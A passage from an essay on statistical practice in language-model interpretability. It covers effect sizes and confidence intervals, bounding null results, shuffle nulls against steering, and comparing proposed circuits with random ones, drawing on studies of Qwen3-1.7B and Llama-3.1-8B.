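A negligible effect can beat the null, especially in a large sample. With a million independent tokens, the correlation between a neuron and a label is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 0.002. A correlation of 0.003 has a p-value of 0.003 and explains 0.0009% of the variance. Someone who used the neuron to guess between two equally common labels would be right about 50.1% of the time. Shuffling the labels doesn't help, because the shuffled correlations are just as tightly concentrated around zero. The 954 standard deviations that Li, Michaud and colleagues reported for the geometry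 of SAE features likewise don't show how large the effect was.

More data also make it easier to detect incidental correlations. If true sentences in a collection are slightly longer than false ones, a neuron that responds weakly to length will show a significant relation with truth, given enough data. Reporting the correlation with its confidence interval, here 0.001 to 0.005, shows that the relation is too weak to be interesting.

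### When nothing beats the null

A study can also miss an effect that is large enough to matter. If a neuron's true correlation with a label is 0.2, a study of 50 sentences will detect it only 28% of the time. Such a study will probably fail to beat the null whether or not the neuron matters.

A claim of absence therefore needs a bound on the effect. Suppose two studies of a neuron find a correlation of 0.05. With 50 sentences, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 0.32, so the result isn't significant and the neuron could still be important. With 5,000 sentences, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.08. This result is significant, yet it is much better evidence that the effect is negligible. The researcher should decide in advance what size of effect would matter, say 0.1, and claim absence only if the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

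Eftekharizadeh's study of cues provides a bound of this kind. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing the direction that encodes the cue had an estimated effect of 0.0000 on how the explanation began, on a scale where changing the cue counts as 1. The interval ran from −0.0029 to 0.0030, so the erasure has at most about 0.3% of the effect of changing the cue. This is strong evidence against one route from the cue to the explanation. The model could still pass the information through another layer or encode it in a way that no single direction captures, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the cue is "not established".

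### The case for cheap tests

Researchers who rely on nulls can reply that a shuffle is an easy way to remove claims that don't deserve further study, and that nobody should have expected it to reveal a mechanism. Méloux and colleagues' own results support this reply, since their comparison with random networks removed most of the apparent findings about parts of speech.

Shuffling the labels tests every feature at once without generating any new text, whereas steering requires new texts for each feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen generated 12,000 texts to screen 50 features by steering, or 240 per feature. At that rate, screening all 32,000 or so features in the SAE would have required nearly eight million texts.

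This is a good defence of using nulls to reject claims, but a weaker one of using them to choose what to study, because a quick test of association can discard the wrong features. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a 2025 study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which found that the features that respond most to a property of the input are rarely the ones that most affect the output. A researcher who steers only the features with the largest activation differences could miss the ones that control the behaviour.

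### Testing circuits against random circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out a particular task. Researchers test it by intervention, for instance by switching off everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Claudia Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies hypothesis tests to circuits by comparing a proposed circuit with random ones. Each value in the null comes from an intervention, so the test addresses whether the network uses these parts more than others.

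Méloux and colleagues cite that study as a forerunner of their general test. Eftekharizadeh's work shows why the random circuits matter. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 most important of 476 components recovered 91% of a cue's effect on the answer. This was only 2.85 times the recovery from random sets of components of the same kinds and from the same layers, which implies that the random sets recovered about 32%. When Eftekharizadeh scored the whole text instead of one position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and one random component reproduced the entire effect. The comparison also favours the chosen components because the random sets, like the random heads in Li, Khargonekar and Shen's study, were not selected by a search.

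A circuit that beats random ones need not be the only one that works. If pathways A and B can each produce a behaviour, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B will both beat random ones. Even if the network normally uses A, switching A off may have no visible effect, because B takes over.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found something similar in Qwen3-1.7B. Subtracting 500 units of any one of three feature directions left recipes and instructions intact, but subtracting all three at once sometimes produced sentences filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 after random edits of about the same size and none of 360 after removing other sets of three features. However, six of the seven came from just two prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting a single feature at the same total strength damaged the text about as much as subtracting three, so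 the size of the edit may explain part of what looks like redundancy.
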